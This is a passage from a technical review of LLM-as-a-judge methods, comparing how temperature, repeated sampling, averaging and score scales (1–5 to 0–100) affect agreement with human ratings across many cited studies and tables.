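Their temperature test shows that reducing noise does not always improve agreement. When ChatGPT could answer only with a number, its correlation with human ratings of coherence was 0.45 at a temperature of 1, 0.39 at 0.7 and 0.36 at 0.3. The first figure comes from 20 samples and the others from five, but with *R* = 0.6, using five samples would lower 0.45 only to 0.43. Random error also shrinks as the temperature falls, which should have raised the correlation. The likely explanation is that temperature changes the expected score as well as the noise around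 it. At low temperatures the expected score moves towards the greedy score, which in this case seems to have matched human ratings less well.

### Ten judgments for each translation

Junczys-Dowmunt (2025), in *GEMBA-MQM V2*, made repeated sampling central to a judge of translations. The paper's subtitle is "Ten Judgments Are Better Than One". The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, lists the errors in a segment, and a program converts them into a negative score using the MQM penalties, with 25 points for each critical error. The procedure for each segment is:

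1. Run the judge ten times at a temperature of 0.4.
2. Remove any score more than two standard deviations from the mean.
3. Sort the remaining scores from best to worst.
4. Average them with weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so that the best score counts most.

Junczys-Dowmunt illustrates this with a German translation of a headline about an art exhibition. Five runs gave it −6, three gave it −11, and the other two gave it −50 and −55. The outlier rule removes the −55 but keeps the −50. The plain mean of all ten scores is about −16.8, the mean of the remaining nine is −12.6, and the weighted average is −8.5.

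The weights favour lenient runs because the model often reports errors that are not there, so they are meant to correct a bias as well as reduce noise. As the number of samples grows, a plain mean approaches the expected score, but this weighted average would drift slowly towards the best score not excluded as an outlier. Junczys-Dowmunt reports that it did better than the plain mean, the geometric mean and the single best score, all of which did better than individual runs.

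On the WMT24 data, the weighted average scored 0.728 and ranked first among the metrics compared, while the reported single runs scored between 0.716 and 0.723. Each score averages the judge's accuracy at ranking whole translation systems and individual segments in three language pairs. The improvement came from ranking segments, where the weighted average matched or beat every reported single run in all three pairs. At least two single runs ranked whole systems more accurately than the weighted average in each pair.

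Noise explains well why repeated sampling helps more with ranking single segments than with ranking systems. A system's score is already an average over many segments, which removes most of the random error, while a single segment's score still has more error for repeated judgments to average out.

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports the official results of the 2025 contest, which were also good. Metrics that did not differ significantly could share a rank.

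| Language pairs | Overall rank | Rank for whole systems | Rank for segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 with reference translations | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 without reference translations | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The organisers also prompted the larger GPT-4.1 for scores directly. On the 14 pairs, it did better than GEMBA-MQM V2 at ranking systems (0.849 against 0.811) but worse at ranking segments (0.489 against 0.533). Averaging may have contributed to GEMBA-MQM V2's advantage on segments, but the two judges also used different models and prompts, so the contest results don't isolate its effect.

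Averaging ten runs does not correct errors introduced by a new version of the model, because all ten runs share them. GPT-4o's results from December 2024 were as good as GPT-4.1-mini's, but when Junczys-Dowmunt tried to reproduce them in May 2025, GPT-4o performed much worse. He recovered the original results only by going back to an older, fixed snapshot of the model.

### How much scores vary between runs

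The possible gain from averaging depends on *R*, which can be estimated from a few recent studies. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini to score two responses to each of 29 questions on a 1–10 scale, 50 times per response at a temperature of 1. The reliability of a single score, measured by the intraclass correlation, was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. By the formula, one score from GPT-4o-mini would reach 76% of the judge's limiting correlation with human scores, and the mean of ten would reach 96%. For GPT-4.1-mini, the figures are 88% and 99%.

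These reliabilities may be lower than in ordinary use. Yagubyan deliberately chose good responses, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4, and *R* falls when texts differ little in quality, even if the random error stays the same. Conversely, the judge in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* may have ranked responses equally well at every temperature because they came from three widely separated levels of sycophancy.

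*Rating Roulette* used Krippendorff's alpha to measure variation in three open models over three runs. On SummaC, a test set where the judge decides whether each summary is factually consistent with its source, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. On MT-Bench, where the judge picks the better of two chatbot conversations or declares a tie, the values were 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56. Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61% of the comparisons.

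The SummaC results include some of the clearest evidence that reducing noise helps by itself. A majority vote over three labels still has only two possible values, so finer scores cannot explain any improvement. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on consistent and inconsistent summaries.

| Judge | Single run, average | Majority of three runs | Sampling turned off |
|---|---|---|---|
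| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

The gains are small, between 1.2 and 2.5 percentage points. Llama 3.1's gain could be due to chance, since its single runs varied with a standard deviation of 2.1 points. For the other two models, the majority vote was more accurate than the best of the three single runs.

Li, Sleem and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of Setting Temperature in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found little sign that a noisier judge agrees less with people at ordinary temperatures. It should agree less if random error accounted for much of the disagreement. They ran two open models ten times in each setting. When the models graded single MT-Bench answers without reasoning first, raising the temperature from 0.01 to 1 lowered consistency between runs from 0.95 to 0.87 for Qwen3-Next and from 0.98 to 0.87 for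 Gemma 3. Agreement with human judgments stayed at 0.54 for Qwen3-Next and went from 0.51 to 0.50 for Gemma 3.

This suggests that most of these judges' disagreement with people is the same in every run. Alternatively, a higher temperature may have improved the expected scores but added noise, so that the two effects roughly cancelled in single runs. Chiang and Lee's results make this plausible, and if it is true, averaging at the higher temperature would reveal the improvement. Li and colleagues' comparison of single runs is consistent with both explanations.

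### Why temperature 0 does not solve the problem

In the SummaC results above, setting the temperature to 0 made all three judges slightly less accurate than an average single run with sampling. Greedy decoding removes the variation between runs, but its score still differs from the expected score by an amount that varies from text to text. Every run repeats the same error, so averaging runs cannot reduce it.

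This also limits what the noise formula can explain. The formula compares one random sample with the mean of several, but Gao and colleagues' rise from 0.51 to 0.55 starts from greedy scores. If a greedy score were as inaccurate as one random sample, that rise would imply an *R* of about 0.84, which is plausible for a good judge, but the two may not be equally inaccurate.

Judges' scores don't always repeat at temperature 0. Yagubyan had judges choose between two responses and measured the average share of verdicts that differed from the majority. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced this share from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. On one question, half of the verdicts still differed at temperature 0.

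*Same Input, Different Scores* (Lau, 2026) found that lowering the temperature reduced score variation much more in some model families than in others. Five models scored a company chatbot's answers for relevance, accuracy and completeness, ten times each at temperatures of 0 and 1. At temperature 0, the variation almost disappeared for Gemini 2.5 Flash and fell clearly for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The variation fell very little for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Haiku's completeness scores varied more at 0 than at 1.

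Tiny numerical differences in how the provider's computers run the model can change a verdict only when the leading options are almost equally likely. For this reason, *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) suggests that a judge whose vote between two responses changes across runs may consider them about equally safe. It recommends repeating the runs for such judges and averaging the results. The average can reveal a near-tie that a single verdict would not show.

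A judge's noise matters more when its score decides whether a text or a model passes a test. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined the safety-evaluation software of Japan's AI Safety Institute. The software did not set a temperature for its judge, so the judge ran at the provider's default of 1. Over 20 identical runs, up to about half of the verdicts on a borderline item disagreed. With the temperature at 0, the verdicts on one or two of seven borderline items still changed between runs, even when Tamba restricted the model to its single most likely token at each step.

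Users cannot always choose the temperature. Tamba reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer support the setting. Anyone using such a model as a judge can still repeat the question and average the answers, but cannot lower the temperature to make them more consistent or raise it to make them more varied.

### Consistent judges that disagree with people

A judge can give almost identical scores each time and still agree poorly with human raters. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B score each of 300 responses from a small language model three times on a 0–100 scale. Nine people scored the same responses.

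| Judge | Responses given the same score all three times | Pearson correlation with human scores | Average difference from human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97.3% | 0.275 | 27.7 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.3% | 0.340 | 18.6 points |

Noise in the human scores cannot explain the low correlations, because the nine raters agreed closely, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.97. Noise in the judges' scores cannot explain them either, because when almost every score repeats exactly, *R* is close to 1 and, by the formula, further runs under the same settings can hardly improve the correlation. If the scores repeated because the temperature was low, sampling at a higher temperature might still give a better expected score.

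The judges' errors also depended on the subject. Llama 3's correlation with human scores was 0.59 for factual questions but only 0.03 for mathematics, where Qwen2.5 reached 0.51. A judge that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones in mathematics will make much the same mistakes in every sample.

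## The view that finer scores add little or do harm

Some researchers find that extra score values soon stop helping an LLM judge, whether the values come from a wider scale or from averaging. Judges leave most of a wide scale unused, and the small differences they do record may not reflect quality. Changing the scale can also change how a judge rates the same text. On this view, moving from five possible scores to about ten may help, but going further adds little or nothing.

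### Five scales on SummEval

In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 score the SummEval summaries on five scales. Three used whole numbers: 1–5, 1–10 and 1–100. On the fourth, GPT-4 could add "strong" or "weak" to a score from 1 to 5, which raised or lowered it by 0.33. On the fifth, it gave the same values as decimals (1, 1.33, 1.67, 2 and so on).

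For each scale, they took one score at temperature 0 and the average of ten scores at temperature 1. The table shows Kendall's *τ* with the expert scores, averaged over the four qualities.

| Scale | Possible single scores | *τ*, one score | Possible averages | *τ*, average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 5 | 0.339 | 41 | 0.397 |
| 1–5 with "strong" or "weak" | 13 | 0.369 | 121 | 0.373 |
| 1–5 in thirds of a point | 13 | 0.413 | 121 | 0.392 |
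| 1–10 | 10 | 0.428 | 91 | 0.389 |
| 1–100 | 100 | 0.383 | 991 | 0.379 |

Among single scores, moving from 1–5 to 1–10 raised *τ* by 0.089, but moving from 1–5 to 1–100 raised it by only half as much. The ten-sample averages were within 0.024 of each other, and the scale with the fewest possible averages did best. Temperature and the number of samples are the same within each column, so neither can explain the differences between scales. The averages are therefore good evidence that extra values eventually stop helping, at least for GPT-4 on these summaries.

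The results also bear on the idea that a judge should have as many possible scores as the human raters. The scale in thirds of a point has the same 13 values that the experts' averages can take. It did better than the 1–5 scale, as Gao and colleagues would expect, but the 1–10 scale did at least as well with fewer values. The wording of a scale can evidently matter as much as the number of values on it, since *τ* was 0.044 lower when GPT-4 expressed the same 13 values with "strong" and "weak" than when it used decimals.

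Coarse scores do seem to hurt GPT-4's performance somewhat on the 1–5 scale. Averaging on that scale raised *τ* by 0.102 for relevance and 0.090 for coherence, but by 0.031 for fluency and 0.008 for consistency. We would expect this pattern if having too few possible scores limits the judge, because the experts seldom tie summaries on relevance or coherence and often tie them on fluency and consistency. On the 1–10 scale, averaging lowered *τ* for all four qualities. On the 1–100 scale, *τ* rose for relevance and fluency and fell for coherence and consistency, so the overall change was tiny.

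Stureborg and colleagues concluded that a judge should give one score from 1 to 10 at temperature 0, without reasoning first. They tested this recipe with GPT-4 Turbo on RoSE, a set of summaries that people rated by how many of the source's facts each one contains. On two of the three parts of RoSE, it did significantly better than their version of G-Eval, which averaged ten samples. The recipe also included a definition of the quality being scored and the steps the human raters had followed, so the test doesn't show how much the scale or the single score contributed.

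### Temperature and reasoning

The fall from 0.428 to 0.389 on the 1–10 scale does not show that averaging does harm, because the temperature also changed from 0 to 1. Stureborg and colleagues name the temperature as a possible cause. The comparison does not include a single score sampled at temperature 1, which would separate the effects of averaging and temperature.

Their figures for agreement between samples suggest that leftover noise is not the main problem. Krippendorff's alpha, averaged over the four qualities, was 0.587 for GPT-4's repeated samples and 0.659 for the human experts. The comparison favours the experts, who had seen each other's scores before revising their own. If the reliability of one sample is about 0.587, the noise formula gives a reliability of 0.93 for the mean of ten. Even an unlimited number of samples would then raise 0.389 only to about 0.40, still below the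 greedy score's 0.428. This is a rough check, because the formula strictly applies to Pearson's *r*, but GPT-4's expected score at temperature 1 seems to match the experts less well than its greedy score does.

A separate test with GPT-3.5 Turbo varied only the temperature and averaged ten samples at each setting. When the judge gave its score without reasoning first, agreement with the experts fell steadily as the temperature rose. When it reasoned first, agreement rose sharply up to a temperature of about 0.5 and then levelled off or fell. Stureborg and colleagues suggest that higher temperatures produce more varied explanations, whose errors partly cancel when the scores are averaged. Still, a single score at temperature 0 without reasoning agreed with the experts more than the best average with reasoning did.

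This helps explain why Gao and colleagues saw steady gains from averaging. Their judges wrote an analysis before each rating, so each sample could draw on a new analysis of the summary. In Stureborg and colleagues' main prompt, GPT-4 gives the score before its reasons, so the reasons cannot affect the score. The studies also measure agreement differently. Stureborg and colleagues report only Kendall's *τ*, which hardly changed with more samples in Gao and colleagues' data either.

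The test with GPT-3.5 Turbo is harder to reconcile with Chiang and Lee's finding that ChatGPT's number-only ratings agreed better with people at higher temperatures. The scale may explain the difference. Chiang and Lee used a 1–5 scale, the only one on which averaging at temperature 1 clearly helped GPT-4, while Stureborg and colleagues' main prompt uses a 1–10 scale. A greedy score on a ten-point scale hides fewer of the judge's smaller preferences, so averaging recovers less, and the harm from a higher temperature may outweigh the benefit.

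### Scores that judges leave unused

A finer scale can add information only if the judge uses the extra values. Stureborg and colleagues examined 64,000 scores that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 gave on a 1–100 scale. Most were between 70 and 100, and almost none were between 1 and 60. The scores also clustered on multiples of 5, with 90 and 95 far more common than 92. People prefer round numbers too, and many school grading systems make little use of marks below 60, so the models may have learned both patterns from human writing.

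In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a wide scale newer judges use. Three models each scored 15,406 chatbot responses once, with greedy decoding. On a 0–100 scale, each model used only 33 to 37 of the 101 values, and 75% to 99.6% of each model's scores were multiples of five. Counting distinct values overstates the detail in the scores, because a value used twice counts as much as one used thousands of times. The table therefore gives the number of equally common scores that would produce as many ties, along with the Spearman correlation with scores from GPT-4, the reference.

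| Judge | Equally common scores, 1–5 | Equally common scores, 0–100 | Spearman, 1–5 | Spearman, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4.2 | 7.0 | 0.685 | 0.722 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.3 | 9.9 | 0.680 | 0.708 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 3.8 | 8.2 | 0.427 | 0.532 |

A scale with twenty times as many values therefore gave only two to three times as many useful levels. By the earlier formula for coarse scales, these increases should have raised the correlation by about 2% for DeepSeek, 4% for Qwen and 3% for Nemotron. The actual gains were 5%, 4% and 25%. Nemotron's gain is much too large to come from fewer ties alone, so the 0–100 prompt probably improved its judgments in some other way.

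These results count against the claim that wide scales do harm. All three judges agreed better with the reference on 0–100 than on 1–5, and the response they scored highest was GPT-4's favourite 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points more often. But agreement with GPT-4 doesn't establish agreement with people. Gondara and colleagues also found no clear practical benefit when they used DeepSeek's scores to choose training data for a small model. No more than one of the four judges used for evaluation rated the models from any one scoring format above those from another, though the test could easily have missed differences below three to five percentage points.

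Some judges use even fewer values. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had models grade answers to Thailand's bar exam on a scale with half points. In the 15 gradings compared across graders, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave only 3.5 or 7.5. In a larger set of 150, it also gave a few scores of 1.5 and 5.5. Its written reasons were coherent legal analyses, so it had apparently understood the task but reduced its conclusions to something like pass or fail. More values on the scale would not help such a judge. Averaging repeated scores could help with borderline answers, but only if the score changes from one sample to the next.

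A judge may also use many scores without reliably telling the levels apart. In ELITR-Bench (2024), a test of how well models answer questions about meetings, Thonet and colleagues had GPT-4 score answers from 1 to 10. Compared with human scores, GPT-4's scores formed only three distinct groups, roughly 1–2, 3–5 and 6–10, and the researchers questioned the usual five- and ten-point scales. By the formula for coarse scales, three equally common levels would still preserve 94% of the correlation a continuous score could reach. This is one reason a judge can rank texts fairly well even if it can't reliably distinguish most of its scores.

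Perez Tapia, Liu and Xue (2026), in *Conversation-as-Data RAG*, cite the ELITR-Bench result as their reason for scoring answers about meetings from 0 to 2. Their LLM judge and their one human rater agreed on the best of three systems but ranked the other two differently. They didn't try a finer scale, so they cannot show whether three levels were enough. A 0–2 scale also may not divide answers at the same points as GPT-4's three groups, since the top group alone covered half of the ten-point scale.

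### Preferences for particular numbers

Alignment, the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and suit people's preferences, may make LLM judges favour certain numbers. In *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared four open models before and after alignment. The models scored translations in seven language pairs on a scale from 0 to 9, and each final score was the average of ten samples at a temperature of 0.7. After alignment, scores often clustered around 8, even though human scores were distributed quite differently across language pairs.

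The most extreme case was Gemma on English–German translations. After alignment, its correlation with human scores fell from 0.33 to 0.08, as nearly all its scores gathered around one value. Averaging ten samples could not fix this, because the model hardly distinguished between translations. On the same translations, the other three models agreed with people better after alignment, even though they favoured particular numbers more strongly. Across models and language pairs, agreement with people tended to be lowest where scores were most concentrated.

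Sato and colleagues then varied the scale. The table gives Pearson correlations between the aligned models' scores and human ratings of grammar corrections. Each model score is again an average of ten samples.

| Judge | 1–5 | 0–9 | 1–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

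Here the widest scale never did better than 1–5. On the English–German translations, moving from 0–9 to 1–100 raised Gemma's correlation from 0.08 to 0.14 but changed the other models' correlations by no more than 0.02. The best scale depends on the model and the task, so Sato and colleagues recommend choosing it with a small set of human scores.

The numbers on a scale can matter even when the number of points stays the same. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had open models rate the coherence of SummEval summaries on four five-point scales that differed only in their starting number. The table shows the Spearman correlations between the models' scores and human scores.

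| Judge | 0–4 | 1–5 | 2–6 | 3–7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.384 | 0.309 | 0.257 | 0.426 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.245 | 0.370 | 0.355 | 0.349 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.452 | 0.468 | 0.313 | 0.336 |

Llama's correlation varied by 0.169 across these scales, far more than most of the gains that researchers attribute to finer scores. On the 2–6 scale, it gave too many summaries a 4, while the smaller Qwen models favoured 2. These biases weaken any simple comparison of 1–5 with 1–10 or 1–100, including those that favour coarse scales, because the longer scales add numbers that the judge may overuse or avoid.

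Fujinuma reduced the problem without adding any score values. The method, contrastive decoding, uses a smaller model from the same family that has similar number preferences. For each possible score, it subtracts a fraction λ of the smaller model's log probability from the main model's:

$$\log p_{\text{main}}(s)-\lambda\log p_{\text{small}}(s)$$

The judge then picks the score with the highest result, so a number that both models tend to choose loses some of its advantage. Qwen2.5 14B's average correlation across the four scales rose from 0.392 to 0.438. The judge still had five possible scores, so at least part of its disagreement with people came from poor use of the scale.

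Newer judges are also sensitive to the numbers on a scale. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5-mini score the same answers on many scales, then converted the results to a 0–100 range. Switching from 0–5 to 0–100 moved the score by more than 10 points for 5% of answers to mathematics problems and 24% of responses in a test of following instructions. Some unusual ranges had much larger effects. On average, 82% of scores on a 6.2–7.2 scale differed by more than 10 points from those on 0–5, compared with 16% on a 6–7 scale. On the 6.2–7.2 scale, a judge that gives a perfect answer 7 instead of 7.2 would lower its converted score by 20 points. Scores from different scales are therefore not interchangeable, though these results don't show which scale agrees best with human raters.

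### People and models on the same scales

Most of these studies changed only the judge's scale, but *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* also changed the scale people used. Twelve graduate students and six LLMs scored 150 items, 25 from each of six datasets, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The students used the three scales in separate sessions, usually at least a week apart, to make them less likely to remember their earlier scores. The models ran at a temperature of 1. The table gives the intraclass correlation, a measure of absolute agreement, between the students' mean score and the models' mean score.

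| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| STS-B (similarity of two sentences) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| ToxiGen (toxicity) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| MoralChoice (moral decisions) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| SummEval (summaries) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness of answers) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench (chatbot conversations) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

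Agreement was highest on the 0–5 scale, both overall and in four of the six datasets. The 0–100 scale came close, and 0–10 was clearly the weakest overall. If finer scales were harmful in themselves, 0–100 should have done worst. The ranking also differs from that of Stureborg and colleagues, who found that GPT-4's single scores did best on a 1–10 scale. With only 25 items per dataset, some of the differences within datasets may be due to chance.

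The advantage of 0–5 did not hold for every model. It gave the highest agreement for GPT-4o, Qwen and DeepSeek and tied with 0–100 for Llama, while Gemini and Mistral did best on 0–100. To check whether temperature affected the result, the researchers ran Llama and Gemini at 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. In these eight comparisons, 0–5 was best five times and tied with 0–100 once. In the other two, 0–100 was ahead by at most 0.006. Temperature therefore doesn't explain why 0–5 did well.

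The study provides little evidence about score granularity, because people and models could give fractions on every scale. A judge could answer 3.7 on the 0–5 scale as easily as 74 on the 0–100 scale, and the mean of six models' scores can take many more values than a single score. The differences between scales are therefore unlikely to come from a shortage of possible scores, and more likely reflect how people and models interpret each range. For example, students and models may have similar ideas of what deserves a 4 out of 5 but different ideas of what deserves an 8 out of 10. Such a difference in level lowers the intraclass correlation.

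## Whether the gain comes from more score values or from less noise

Averaging more samples both adds possible scores and reduces random error, so researchers cannot use a curve of correlation against the number of samples to tell which change matters. They have to vary one and hold the other fixed.

The two effects also overlap, since a judge that cannot give a score between two whole numbers may switch between them from sample to sample.

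### What coarse scores cost by themselves

The earlier formula for coarse scales assumed that texts spread evenly over the range of quality. If quality follows a bell curve instead, coarse scores cost somewhat more. Let the judge's underlying score *X* have a standard normal distribution, and let the judge report 1 plus the number of cut points that *X* exceeds. Each cut point *c* adds φ(*c*), the height of the bell curve at *c*, to the covariance between reported and underlying scores. The fraction of the correlation that survives is then

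$$\mathrm{corr}(f(X),X)=\frac{\sum_j \varphi(c_j)}{\sigma_f}$$

where σ<sub>f</sub> is the standard deviation of the reported scores. The table applies the formula to several judges. "Best cut points" means the ones that preserve the most correlation.

| Scores the judge uses | Fraction of correlation kept |
|---|---|
| 2 values, best cut point (50% each) | 0.80 |
| 2 values, split 70% to 30% | 0.76 |
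| 2 values, split 90% to 10% | 0.58 |
| 3 values, best cut points | 0.90 |
| 4 values, best cut points | 0.94 |
| 5 values, best cut points | 0.96 |
| 5 values, given to 1%, 4%, 15%, 60% and 20% of texts | 0.89 |
| 13 values, best cut points | over 0.99 |

On these figures, going from five well-used values to 13 would raise a correlation only from 0.53 to just under 0.55. A judge that mostly uses two or three values can lose 10% to 20% of its correlation, or more if it gives nearly every text the same score.

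The lopsided five-value judge in the table ties 42% of pairs, close to the 45% that Gao and colleagues report for GPT-4 Turbo's greedy scores. Coarse scores alone would lower its correlation from 0.55 to 0.49, so they could explain the whole rise from 0.51 to 0.55 in Gao and colleagues' data. But the noise formula can explain it too, so the size of the gain doesn't show whether it comes from more score values or from less noise.

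Statisticians have studied this loss for decades, mostly in questionnaires. In a simulation in mmmlab's *Correlation Attenuation for Categorical Variables* (2023), splitting one of two continuous variables into groups of 70% and 30% lowered their correlation from 0.51 to 0.38, about what the formula predicts. *Scale Coarseness as a Methodological Artifact* (Aguinis, Pierce and Culpepper, 2009) calculates that measuring both variables on five-point scales lowers a correlation of 0.50 to 0.44, a factor of about 0.94 for each scale. *Biases induced by coarse measurement scales* (Krieg, 1999) reports that the bias can depend on the mean of the scores, which matters for LLM judges because their scores often cluster near the top of the scale.

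Aguinis and colleagues also explain that, unlike random error, this loss does not cancel out when more questions are asked, because a person whose true opinion is 4.4 has to answer 4 on every five-point question. They cite a 1971 experiment in which 18 groups of students used scales of 2 to 19 points, and reliability did not depend on the number of points. For people, then, the number of values and the amount of noise can vary separately. An LLM judge may behave differently, because a new scale can also change which numbers it tends to give.

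Two papers bear on the idea that a judge should have as many possible scores as the human raters. Onoshima and Shiina (2019), in *Some Considerations on Correlation Coefficients Computed from Categorical Data*, describe how categories bias Pearson's *r*. Shiina (2022), in *Aberrant Behavior of Pearson's Correlation Coefficient and its remedy*, reports that *r* cannot reach 1 or −1 when the two variables have different numbers of categories. A perfect correlation must pair each judge score with exactly one human score, so this limit matters only for the nearly perfect judges discussed earlier. Shiina also found that *r* underestimates the true correlation less as the number of categories grows.

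### Combining the same samples in different ways

One way to separate the two effects is to take several samples but combine them without creating new score values. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) did this on BiGGen-Bench, a collection of open-ended tasks with hand-written scoring criteria. They sampled five scores per response and combined them by majority vote, median and mean. The judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, saw a reference answer and a description of each score from 1 to 5. The majority vote and the median of five whole-number scores are always whole numbers, so both methods keep the scale at five possible scores, while the mean allows 21.

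| Judge | Greedy score | Majority | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 0.635 | 0.647 | 0.648 | 0.666 |
| GPT-4o, score only | 0.636 | 0.643 | 0.651 | 0.664 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, reasoning first | 0.593 | 0.625 | 0.624 | 0.641 |

*Correlation with human scores.*

For GPT-4o with reasoning, the median added 0.013 to the greedy score's correlation without introducing any new score values, and the mean added another 0.018. For Llama, the median made the larger contribution, adding 0.031, and the mean added another 0.017. Yamauchi and colleagues repeated the test with prompts that left out the criteria, the reference answer or both, for 12 comparisons in all. The mean did best in all 12, and the median beat the greedy score in 11. On average, the median added 0.016 and the mean another 0.021.

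The 0.016 and the 0.021 do not cleanly separate the effect of less noise from the effect of more score values. Some of the 0.021 may also come from less noise, because a mean cancels random error more efficiently than a median does. The 0.016 is also an uncertain measure of noise reduction, because its baseline is a greedy score, which can be better or worse than one random sample.

The noise formula allows a rough check. With reasoning, Krippendorff's alpha between the five samples was 0.908 for GPT-4o and 0.806 for Llama. If we take these as the reliability of one sample and work back from the correlations of the five-sample means, a single random sample should correlate at about 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.59 for Llama. The correlations for the greedy scores were almost exactly the same. The noise formula therefore accounts for nearly the whole gain, including the part lost when the researchers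 use a median instead of a mean.

These two results are compatible because noise and coarseness overlap. Yamauchi and colleagues suggest that the mean does best because it can express a 4.5 when the judge's scores are split between 4 and 5. The formula treats that variation as noise. A median or a majority vote gives one score or the other, so much of the error remains. For a judge like this, the gain can't be cleanly attributed to either less noise or more values, because removing the noise requires the extra values.

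Noise reduction can still help where extra values play no part, as with the majority votes on two-way labels in *Rating Roulette*.

### Expected scores without sampling noise

The opposite test removes sampling noise and changes only the number of score values. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reads the probability of each score directly from the model, as G-Eval did with GPT-3.5.

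The study tested the judges on pairs of responses in which one was known to be better. It used 2,985 pairs from RewardBench and the 1,132 pairs from MT-Bench on which the human judges were unanimous. The judge scored each response separately and earned one point for scoring the better response higher, half a point for a tie and nothing for the wrong order. The results therefore measure how accurately the judges predict preferences, and they do not translate directly into correlations.

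The researchers turned each distribution into a score in several ways. The mode is the greedy score. The rounded mean is the expected score rounded to the nearest whole number, so it has as many possible values as the mode. The table gives the accuracy of judges that scored without reasoning.

| Judge and test | Scale | Mode | Median | Rounded mean | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 1–9 | 84.0% | 84.6% | 85.2% | 88.0% |
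| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 1–99 | 81.7% | 85.2% | 86.5% | 86.7% |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 1–9 | 80.5% | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.2% |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 1–99 | 78.4% | 81.5% | 82.7% | 82.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RewardBench | 1–9 | 72.2% | 73.6% | 75.0% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RewardBench | 1–99 | 72.0% | 76.5% | 78.5% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MT-Bench | 1–9 | 71.9% | 73.9% | 75.0% | 81.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MT-Bench | 1–99 | 75.1% | 80.1% | 80.7% | 81.3% |

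On the nine-point scale, replacing the mode with the rounded mean changed accuracy by between −0.3 and 3.1 points. Using the unrounded mean added another 2.8 to 6.5 points. Sampling noise cannot explain this second gain, because the rounded and unrounded means come from the same probabilities. This is the best evidence that finer scores can help by themselves.

On RewardBench, the unrounded mean gained accuracy almost entirely by breaking ties. When the mode, median or rounded mean put one response ahead, its accuracy was within half a percentage point of the unrounded mean's. GPT-4o's rounded mean tied 16% of the pairs, and the unrounded mean picked the better response in 67% of those. A tie already counts as half correct, so breaking the ties should add 17 percentage points on 16% of the pairs, or 2.7 points overall, close to the measured gain of 2.8. Random fractions would have added nothing,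 so the fractions in the judge's mean scores must contain information about quality.

The fractional part of the mean stops adding useful information somewhere between 9 and 99 score values. On the 99-point scale, GPT-4o's rounded mean tied only 3% of RewardBench pairs, and the unrounded mean ranked 53% of those tied pairs correctly, barely better than guessing. With unrounded means, the 99-point scale gave no clear benefit over the 9-point scale. Llama scored 79.3% on RewardBench with both scales, while GPT-4o scored 1.3 percentage points lower with 99 values than with 9. Part of GPT-4o's drop may be an artefact, because OpenAI's API returns probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, which covered 88% of the probability on RewardBench with the 99-point scale.

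Asking for a finer score did much less than calculating one, as the tie rates on RewardBench show.

| Judge | Scale | Mode | Median | Rounded mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1–9 | 17% | 17% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 1–99 | 20% | 9% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1–9 | 35% | 29% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1–99 | 24% | 11% | 7% |

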